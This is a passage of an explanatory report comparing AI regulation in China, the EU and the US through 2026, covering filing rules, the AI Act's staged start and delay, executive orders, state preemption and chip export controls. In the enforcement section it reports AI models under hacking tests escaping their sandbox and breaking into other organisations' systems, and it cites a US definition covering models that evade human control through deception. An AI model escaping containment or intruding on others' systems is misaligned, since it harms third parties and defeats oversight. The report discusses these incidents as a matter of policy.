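These numbers are only modest evidence of safety. The company writes the questions and marks the answers before any official sees them, and 100 bad answers in 1,000 is a lot for a service with millions of users. The list of risks omits models that could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape their developer's control.

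TC260-003 was a technical document with no legal force of its own, but companies followed it because the CAC could refuse a filing. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept the main pass marks. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, unlike the mandatory one for AI labels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the final version adds detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data. CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so fast.

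The CAC had counted 1,245 completed filings by the end of October 2026. It also acts against products that skip the procedure. In June 2025 it reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. The campaign's targets included unfiled services.

### One chatbot, four sets of rules

If a Californian company with no EU office had opened a chatbot to the public in every country on 30 November 2022, and regulators had treated it as they treated ChatGPT, its duties would have taken effect in the following order.

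| Date | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Italy and the rest of the EU | have a legal basis for using personal data, explain the use, keep the data accurate |
| 30 November 2022 | China | keep out illegal content and fake news |
| 30 November 2022 | US | do not deceive consumers; in California, do not pass a bot off as a person to sell something or sway a vote |
| 14 December 2022 | China | file the algorithm, if the service can influence public opinion |
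| 10 January 2023 | China | mark the output, verify users' identities, keep logs |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy | stop processing the data of people in Italy |
| 30 April 2023 | Italy | meet the first seven demands |
| July 2023 | US | answer a compulsory federal request for documents |
| 15 August 2023 | China | pass a security assessment and file the service |
| 1 May 2024 | Utah | tell users who ask that they are talking to AI |
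| 2 August 2025 | EU | document new general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | tell users that they are talking to AI |

The December date comes from the algorithm registry's deadline of 10 working days after launch. The Federal Trade Commission sent the document request to OpenAI in an investigation that became public on 13 July 2023.

Some of these dates need qualification. OpenAI argued in court in Rome that the Garante had not properly shown that the GDPR applied to it from launch day, and the court did not rule on the point. The March 2023 order bound only OpenAI, so a rival chatbot with the same faults could have kept operating in Italy until the Garante acted against it. The Chinese rows before August 2023 come from rules that officials wrote for news feeds and synthetic media.

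Still, the sequence holds up fairly well. Italy was the first of the four to order a chatbot company to stop processing users' data, and it did so twice before the CAC had published a draft. China's reported ban on Tencent and Ant Group offering ChatGPT came within weeks of the Replika order, but it bound those platforms, not ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. China was the first to put into force a rule written for generative AI. In the US, no law aimed at generative AI applied to OpenAI until Utah's, 17 months after ChatGPT's launch, and it required only that the chatbot disclose that it was AI when a user asked.

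### Chinese rules since 2025

In October 2025 China's legislature tightened the Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above the Interim Measures, with effect from 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision, but places no duty on companies. The changes to penalties matter more for chatbots, because the Interim Measures take their fines from this law, among others. A provider that fails to stop banned content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious, a hundred times the maximum in the April 2023 draft of the measures.

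The CAC has also turned to the kind of product Italy started with. Its draft measures on human-like AI services, published on 27 December 2025, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and build an emotional bond with the user. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous chatting, and a human would have to take over when a user talks explicitly of suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have to undergo a security assessment.

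These duties go well beyond the age gate and privacy notice that the Garante, which could use only data protection law, asked of Replika. China was behind two American states on this subject. New York's law on AI companions applied from 5 November 2025 and California's from 1 January 2026, and both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

China has meanwhile moved further from passing a single AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but the 2025 plan left it out. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This suggests that China will issue more measures like those of 2023, each for one type of service.

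## The EU AI Act, from proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, four months before the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The EU was ahead of China by date of proposal, but it took more than three years to adopt the Act. By February 2025, when the Act's first bans began to apply, China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI were already in force.

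### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission modelled its draft on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a lift or a toy is safe before selling it. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned four practices, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, required some disclosure for a few others and left the rest alone. The disclosure duties covered deepfakes and chatbots, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

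Sorting AI systems by purpose works for software that ranks job applications, but it works badly for a large language model, which the same customer can use both to rank job applications and to write a birthday poem. The draft put no duties on the developer of such a model.

The member states began working to close this gap a year before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body in which national governments vote on laws), proposed an article on "general purpose AI systems" that mostly exempted their developers from the Act's requirements. France, which took the chair in 2022, reversed that approach. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 would have applied many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. ChatGPT had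 come out six days earlier, after the governments' ambassadors had settled the text in November.

ChatGPT's influence is much clearer in the European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023. It would have required developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them, regardless of how customers used them. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead, without penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to catch up with OpenAI.

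Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It imposed documentation and copyright duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and added safety duties only for those with the most powerful models. Rules for general-purpose models were already under discussion before ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT probably explains why these models got their own chapter instead of an extension of the high-risk rules.

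### Adoption and the staged start

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act is dated 13 June, the day it was signed. The EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August. No company had a new duty on that date, although press reports often give it as the start of the rules. The duties start in stages, and an amendment in 2026 changed some of the dates.

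| Part of the Act | In the 2021 draft | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | four of them | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| General-purpose models | no | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency (Article 50) | mostly | 2 August 2026 (marking by 2 December 2026 for older systems) | €15 million or 3% |
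| Ban on AI for intimate fakes and child abuse material | no | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | yes | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | yes | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | €15 million or 3% |

Some duties took effect before the penalties for breaching them. The chapter on fines did not apply until 2 August 2025, so the bans applied for six months without fines. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began a year later, on 2 August 2026.

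### What the Act requires, and of whom

The eight original bans include manipulative AI that causes harm, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people or suspects in serious crimes, or to respond to terrorist threats.

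The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of one, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk if its use is on the Act's own list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and border control. The European Commission gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

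The developer of a high-risk system, whom the Act calls the provider, must:

- manage its risks and control the quality of its training data
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- design it so that a person can oversee it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- assess whether it conforms to the Act before selling it, and in most cases register it in an EU database

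For most uses on the list, providers carry out this assessment themselves, which critics see as the Act's main weakness. New York's hiring law had a similar problem because it left employers to decide whether it applied to them. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to supervise the systems. A credit agency like SCHUFA would have its own duties as a provider.

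Article 50 covers cases where the main danger is that people are misled. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it, except where the system only assists with ordinary editing. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose it, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Deployers of emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it.

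The machine-readable mark resembles the implicit label in China's 2025 rules, but unlike those rules, the Act does not require platforms to check uploads for the mark. The Act also does not treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, so someone who posts a deepfake for fun has no duty under Article 50, whereas a Chinese user has to declare it.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give the companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of most open-source models have only the last two duties. The heavier safety duties start at 10^25 operations of training compute.

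The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put an AI system or model on the EU market, and to foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the EU. It also binds importers, distributors and, unlike the CAC's rules, public bodies. It exempts military, defence and national security uses, private use, and research and testing before a product goes on the market.

For a banned practice, the ceiling on the fine depends on the size of the company:

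maximum fine = the higher of €35 million and 0.07 × worldwide annual turnover

The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small companies the ceiling is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. The fine for misleading a regulator can reach €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The maximum under China's amended Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, about a twenty-fifth of the EU's €35 million.

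### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The high-risk requirements are general. Training data, for example, must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify how to measure this or what result is good enough. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume it complies unless there is evidence otherwise.

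The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that were to supervise companies and approve the outside assessors.

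In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package. The duties would start after a decision that the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament (2026) first adopted amendments on 26 March. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers had expected an agreement in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it. The final text moves machinery, one of these product groups, from the Act's main requirements to its own sector's law.

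The research service says that the Council and Parliament adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026. That date cannot be right, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal, the authentic text of EU laws, shows that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

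The amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning about it, and lowered the maximum for most fines on medium-sized companies, but not for fines over banned practices.

The Act became stricter in one respect on 2 December 2026, when a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. Unlike the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, the EU ban also applies to companies that supply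 the tools.

Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking their output under Article 50. Newer systems had to comply from August. The other December change took effect on the same day, so a company with an older image generator had to add marking and check its safeguards by then.

The amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include ChatGPT. A company in OpenAI's position should therefore face one regulator under the Act from the start. Italy lost its fine against OpenAI because of a dispute over which regulator had authority, and such a dispute is now less likely to recur. Data protection cases still follow the GDPR's rules.

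### The case for the delay and the case against it

Lawmakers argue in the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) that keeping the August 2026 date without standards or working national authorities would have raised costs out of proportion to the benefit. A maker of CV-sorting software would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" meant, pay for an assessment on that basis and perhaps redo it when the standard appeared. The bans, the transparency duties and the rules on general-purpose models all kept their main dates. The GDPR and discrimination law still protect job applicants and borrowers in the meantime.

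The CAC's generative AI measures applied in China six months before the standard that set the pass marks came out, but the CAC reviewed every service before launch and could settle doubts case by case. Most providers of high-risk systems in the EU have to judge their own compliance, with no official to ask, so they depend on standards far more than Chinese chatbot companies did. This is a reasonable argument for some delay in the EU.

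Critics object to the amendment for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that Brussels has only gained time with changes she calls "more cosmetic than real". Digital rights groups, including EDRi, opposed the omnibus as a retreat from protections that lawmakers had already agreed.

The digital rights groups' objection to the delay is stronger than its length suggests, because some systems may never have to comply. If a maker sells even one unit before the new date, the high-risk duties will not apply to that unit or to later units of the same type and model unless the design changes significantly. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that never has to meet the requirements because its maker sold the first copy in November 2027. Frequent software changes will limit this, but the Act leaves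 room to argue about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Commission's original proposal to delay the high-risk duties would have given companies time to adjust after standards appeared, up to a final deadline. Under the fixed dates, the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. After two missed deadlines, the EU could again have to choose between delaying the duties and applying them without standards.

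### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is small for the number of companies and models it has to cover.

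The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most powerful models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the regulator, describes the regulator's approach up to then as very cooperative. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, says the requests went to more than thirty providers and that one set concerned safety and another copyright.

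In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models being tested for hacking ability had escaped the test environment onto the public internet and broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to Yicai. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open proceedings that month. The companies could face fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales.

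Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that whether the Act covers the incidents is open to dispute. The companies' best argument is probably the exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market. The counterargument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's server is acting outside the laboratory. However, that wording was written for planned trials, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as one.

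More than five and a half years after the Act was proposed, its rules for general-purpose models still have no date of first enforcement, because a request for information is neither an order nor a penalty.

### Whether it is the first comprehensive AI law

China's deep synthesis and generative AI rules were in force before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the Commission is wrong to call the Act the first legal framework on AI. The Commission also calls it the first comprehensive one, and whether that is true depends on how "comprehensive" is defined.

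The EU AI Act covers uses of AI that China's rules do not. The Chinese rules apply to internet services such as feeds, synthetic media and chatbots, and none of them covers software that marks school exams, controls a surgical robot or assesses asylum claims at a border. The Act covers all of these with one definition of AI and one scale of fines, and it binds police forces and ministries as well as companies. It also ranks above national law, while the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China rank near the bottom of Chinese law. On recommendation algorithms, however, the Act does less than the Chinese provisions of 2021. The Parliament's 2023 position would have classified the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act does not, and the EU regulates them through the Digital Services Act instead.

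Judging by the dates of proposal and adoption, the EU AI Act has a sound claim to be the first comprehensive binding AI law, though a few other laws could compete for that title. Peru passed a general AI law in July 2023, but it is a short text that promotes the technology and sets principles, without penalties for companies. Colorado's governor signed an AI act on 17 May 2024, four days before the Council's final vote on the EU law, but it concerns discrimination in important decisions about people, and the state later postponed it. The EU proposed its law well before either of these, and neither is as broad.

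On the date of application it is shakier, because the Act does not yet apply in full. The amendment added six articles to the original 113. Of these 119, Articles 6 to 27, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties that go with them, are still waiting, apart from one paragraph on guidelines:

(119 − 22) ÷ 119 ≈ 0.82

About four fifths of the Act's articles therefore applied in December 2026. That share includes ten articles on standards, conformity assessment and registration that formally apply but have little practical effect until the high-risk duties start. Without them, the share falls to about 73 per cent. Many of the remaining articles set up committees or procedures. The largest single part of the Act, measured by what companies have to do, does not yet apply.

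The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules strengthens South Korea's claim. When Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the EU rules were due within seven months. They are now due in late 2027 and 2028. Korea's grace period on penalties weakens its claim, but its government can fairly say that it put a general AI law into force in one step while the EU was still postponing parts of its own.

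## US executive orders on AI, 2019 to 2026

While the EU spent more than three years on one law, the US Congress passed no general AI law, and presidents made policy by executive order. Almost all of these orders are addressed to federal agencies. Biden's Order 14110 led to a duty on AI developers that lasted less than a year. Export controls on chips, which rest on a different statute, have bound companies since 2022.

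| Date | Federal action | Duty on private firms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Order 13859, on AI leadership | none |
| December 2020 | Order 13960, on the government's own AI | none |
| October 2022 | export controls on AI chips | get a licence before selling to China |
| July 2023 | company commitments | none (voluntary) |
| October 2023 | Order 14110, on safe AI | report on the largest models |
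| January 2025 | export control on model weights | get a licence, but never enforced |
| January 2025 | Order 14179, on removing barriers | none |
| December 2025 | Order 14365, against state AI laws | none |
| June 2026 | Order 14409, on frontier models | none (voluntary) |
| September 2026 | White House accord | none (voluntary) |

### Instructions to agencies, 2019 and 2020

Trump's order of 11 February 2019 made AI research a priority for federal agencies and told them to open more of their data and computing power to researchers. It also told the White House budget office to write guidance for agencies that regulate AI in the private sector, which the office published in November 2020. The guidance told regulators not to hamper innovation needlessly and to consider pilot schemes and voluntary standards before writing new rules, so its main effect on companies was to make new duties less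 likely.

Trump's order of 3 December 2020 covered the government's own use of AI. It required agencies to follow nine principles and publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems, except sensitive ones. The inventory resembles New York City's directory of algorithms. The order came a year before China adopted its algorithm registry, but the inventory covers only public bodies. Congress wrote the inventory into statute in 2022.

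### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy), to develop watermarks for generated audio and images, and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could keep those promises without changing an existing product.

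No agency could fine a company simply for breaking one of these commitments. The closest thing to a sanction was the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive practices, since a company that publicly promises a test and skips it may be misleading its customers. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### What Order 14110 made companies report

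Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order fills more than thirty pages of the Federal Register (2023), the government's official gazette, and mostly assigns tasks to agencies. Section 4.2, the part aimed at companies, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities to attack, or evading human control through deception. A model could meet this definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

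A developer had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what it had done in response.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

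Nobody can tell what a model will be capable of before training it, so the order set interim thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote better ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the model threshold in under two weeks:

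10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

In practice, training runs well below the theoretical maximum speed, so it would take longer. Less than six weeks after Biden signed the order, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 for the AI Act's safety duties. Later American state laws reuse Biden's higher figure.

The general threshold was high for its time. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, which put it below the threshold. The duty therefore mattered mostly for general models that companies were still planning or training. The biological threshold was easier to reach. The start-up EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold, to train ESM3, a protein model it released in June 2024.

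The duty was also narrower than the phrase "share safety test results" suggests. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, published guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication, but if it had run none, it had no results to report. Section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to delay or forbid a release. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully refuses to supply required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

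Section 4.2 also required Commerce to use a separate emergency-powers law to propose rules for American cloud providers. The rules would have required providers to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce published a draft in January 2024 but did not finish the rules before Biden left office.

### The reports, the draft rule and the revocation

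Companies filed reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In a Federal Register notice (2024), BIS wrote that it had collected the information the order called for, and it made arrangements for companies that had already completed the survey. It did not name the companies or say how many had answered, and the Defense Production Act protects their answers as confidential.

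The survey was a one-time exercise, but in the same notice, dated 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. BIS could also have sent companies follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

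BIS never finalized the rule proposed in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. A site that tracks federal rulemaking still listed the rule as a proposal in February 2026, and BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn it.

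Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, which cancelled a list of Biden's orders, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The compulsory reporting had lasted 360 days, counting from the survey. BIS had not finished its rule, so the new administration avoided the further round of notice and comment that repealing a finished rule would normally require.

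The revocation left in place the authority BIS had used for the survey, which President Obama had delegated to Commerce in a 2012 general order on defence resources. A later president could therefore send a similar survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

### Whether the Act allowed it

The statute lets the president require reports from "any person" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Relying on that wording, BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, intelligence equipment and security software already use AI, and that more capable models will matter more to them. BIS concluded that the government needs to know who is building such models, whether the models are reliable, and how well companies protect them from theft or tampering.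 It also needs to know what an enemy could do with them, so that it can invest in defences.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. Mehra objects that Congress wrote the Act to secure goods. That objection applies most strongly to the test results, since knowing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen does little to show whether the army can buy enough good software. On that reading, Biden used a supply law to regulate safety because he could not get a safety law through Congress. The defenders' best reply is that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and that BIS regularly uses the same power to survey other industries.

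The one-off survey looks fairly safe on this reading because it closely resembles an industry study. An open-ended duty to report every quarter would have been harder to defend, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. No court decided the question, because Trump revoked the order first.

### Trump's orders since 2025

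Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that hindered American AI leadership. It also called for an action plan within 180 days. Like the orders of 2019 and 2020, it imposed no duties on companies.

An order of July 2025 comes closer to a binding rule. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write those standards into their contracts. These terms can bind a company that sells to the government, but only because it signed the contract. The administration's AI.gov site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, also lists AI orders on childhood cancer research and on the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

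By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software vulnerabilities, which gave the administration a reason to look at the models themselves. The White House planned an order for May, but Trump cancelled the signing, saying he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). He signed a narrower version, Order 14409, on 2 June.

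The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the developer of a qualifying model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get the model early. An earlier outline set this period at 90 days. The signed text rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, which Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes as more favourable to industry.

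The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. Trump's order is more ambitious in one respect, because officials can test the model itself if the company agrees, whereas under section 4.2 of Biden's order they received only the developer's account of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release, so Trump's order mainly formalizes an existing arrangement. Because the tests are secret, developers also cannot work out for themselves whether they are covered, as they could under Biden's order by counting computing operations.

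Trump then returned to voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, after the incidents in which AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Five of the six had already made the 2023 commitments to Biden, and no regulator can enforce either document. The European AI Office responded to the same incidents with formal requests for information, which can lead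 to fines.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order doesn't change any company's duties, but anyone who later searches for federal AI rules by name may miss some.

### Overriding state laws

The federal government has put few duties on AI developers, so most of the American rules that bind them come from the states. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Many AI companies want one national standard in place of these state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have been tied to broadband grants.

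Trump revived the idea with Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband programme once networks are built. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its two main legal complaints are that some states regulate business beyond their borders and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

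Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid regulation under one can override state law, so an AI company that stopped obeying a state law because of Order 14365 would have no defence in court. The order's commitment to work with Congress on a national standard is a partial admission of this. Its complaint that state laws reach beyond state borders has also been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even if the farm is in another state.

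The administration has so far had more success with politicians than with judges. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act. Before any court ruled, the legislature rewrote the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The original act, due to apply from the end of June, never took effect. The replacement relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

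On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's give way wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The theory is that a state that makes a developer alter truthful output is requiring it to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, so the theory will have little effect until a court adopts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, treats a court ruling and a federal statute as still to come.

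Congress has several AI proposals before it. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. It also reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, or protections for minors.

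On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the bill into a minimum standard that would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. The original bill and Trahan's version would have opposite effects on California. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes the House more likely to adopt the minimum standard. Courts would then have to decide when a state law counts as stricter.

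Senate negotiators have proposed going further on safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models. This would be the first federal power to stop a model's release.

### Export controls

The federal AI rules that most clearly bind companies are export controls. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below them. Breaking export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In April 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement to the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and the company warned investors of accounting charges of up to $5.5 billion.

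The chip controls took effect three months before China's deep synthesis provisions did. The controls govern who may buy the hardware, not what anyone may do with a model, so they do not make the US the first to regulate generative AI.

In its last week, the Biden administration extended export controls to AI models themselves. A January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created export category 4E091 for model weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. It covered certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded models whose weights anyone could download. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI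 Diffusion Rule* (2025).

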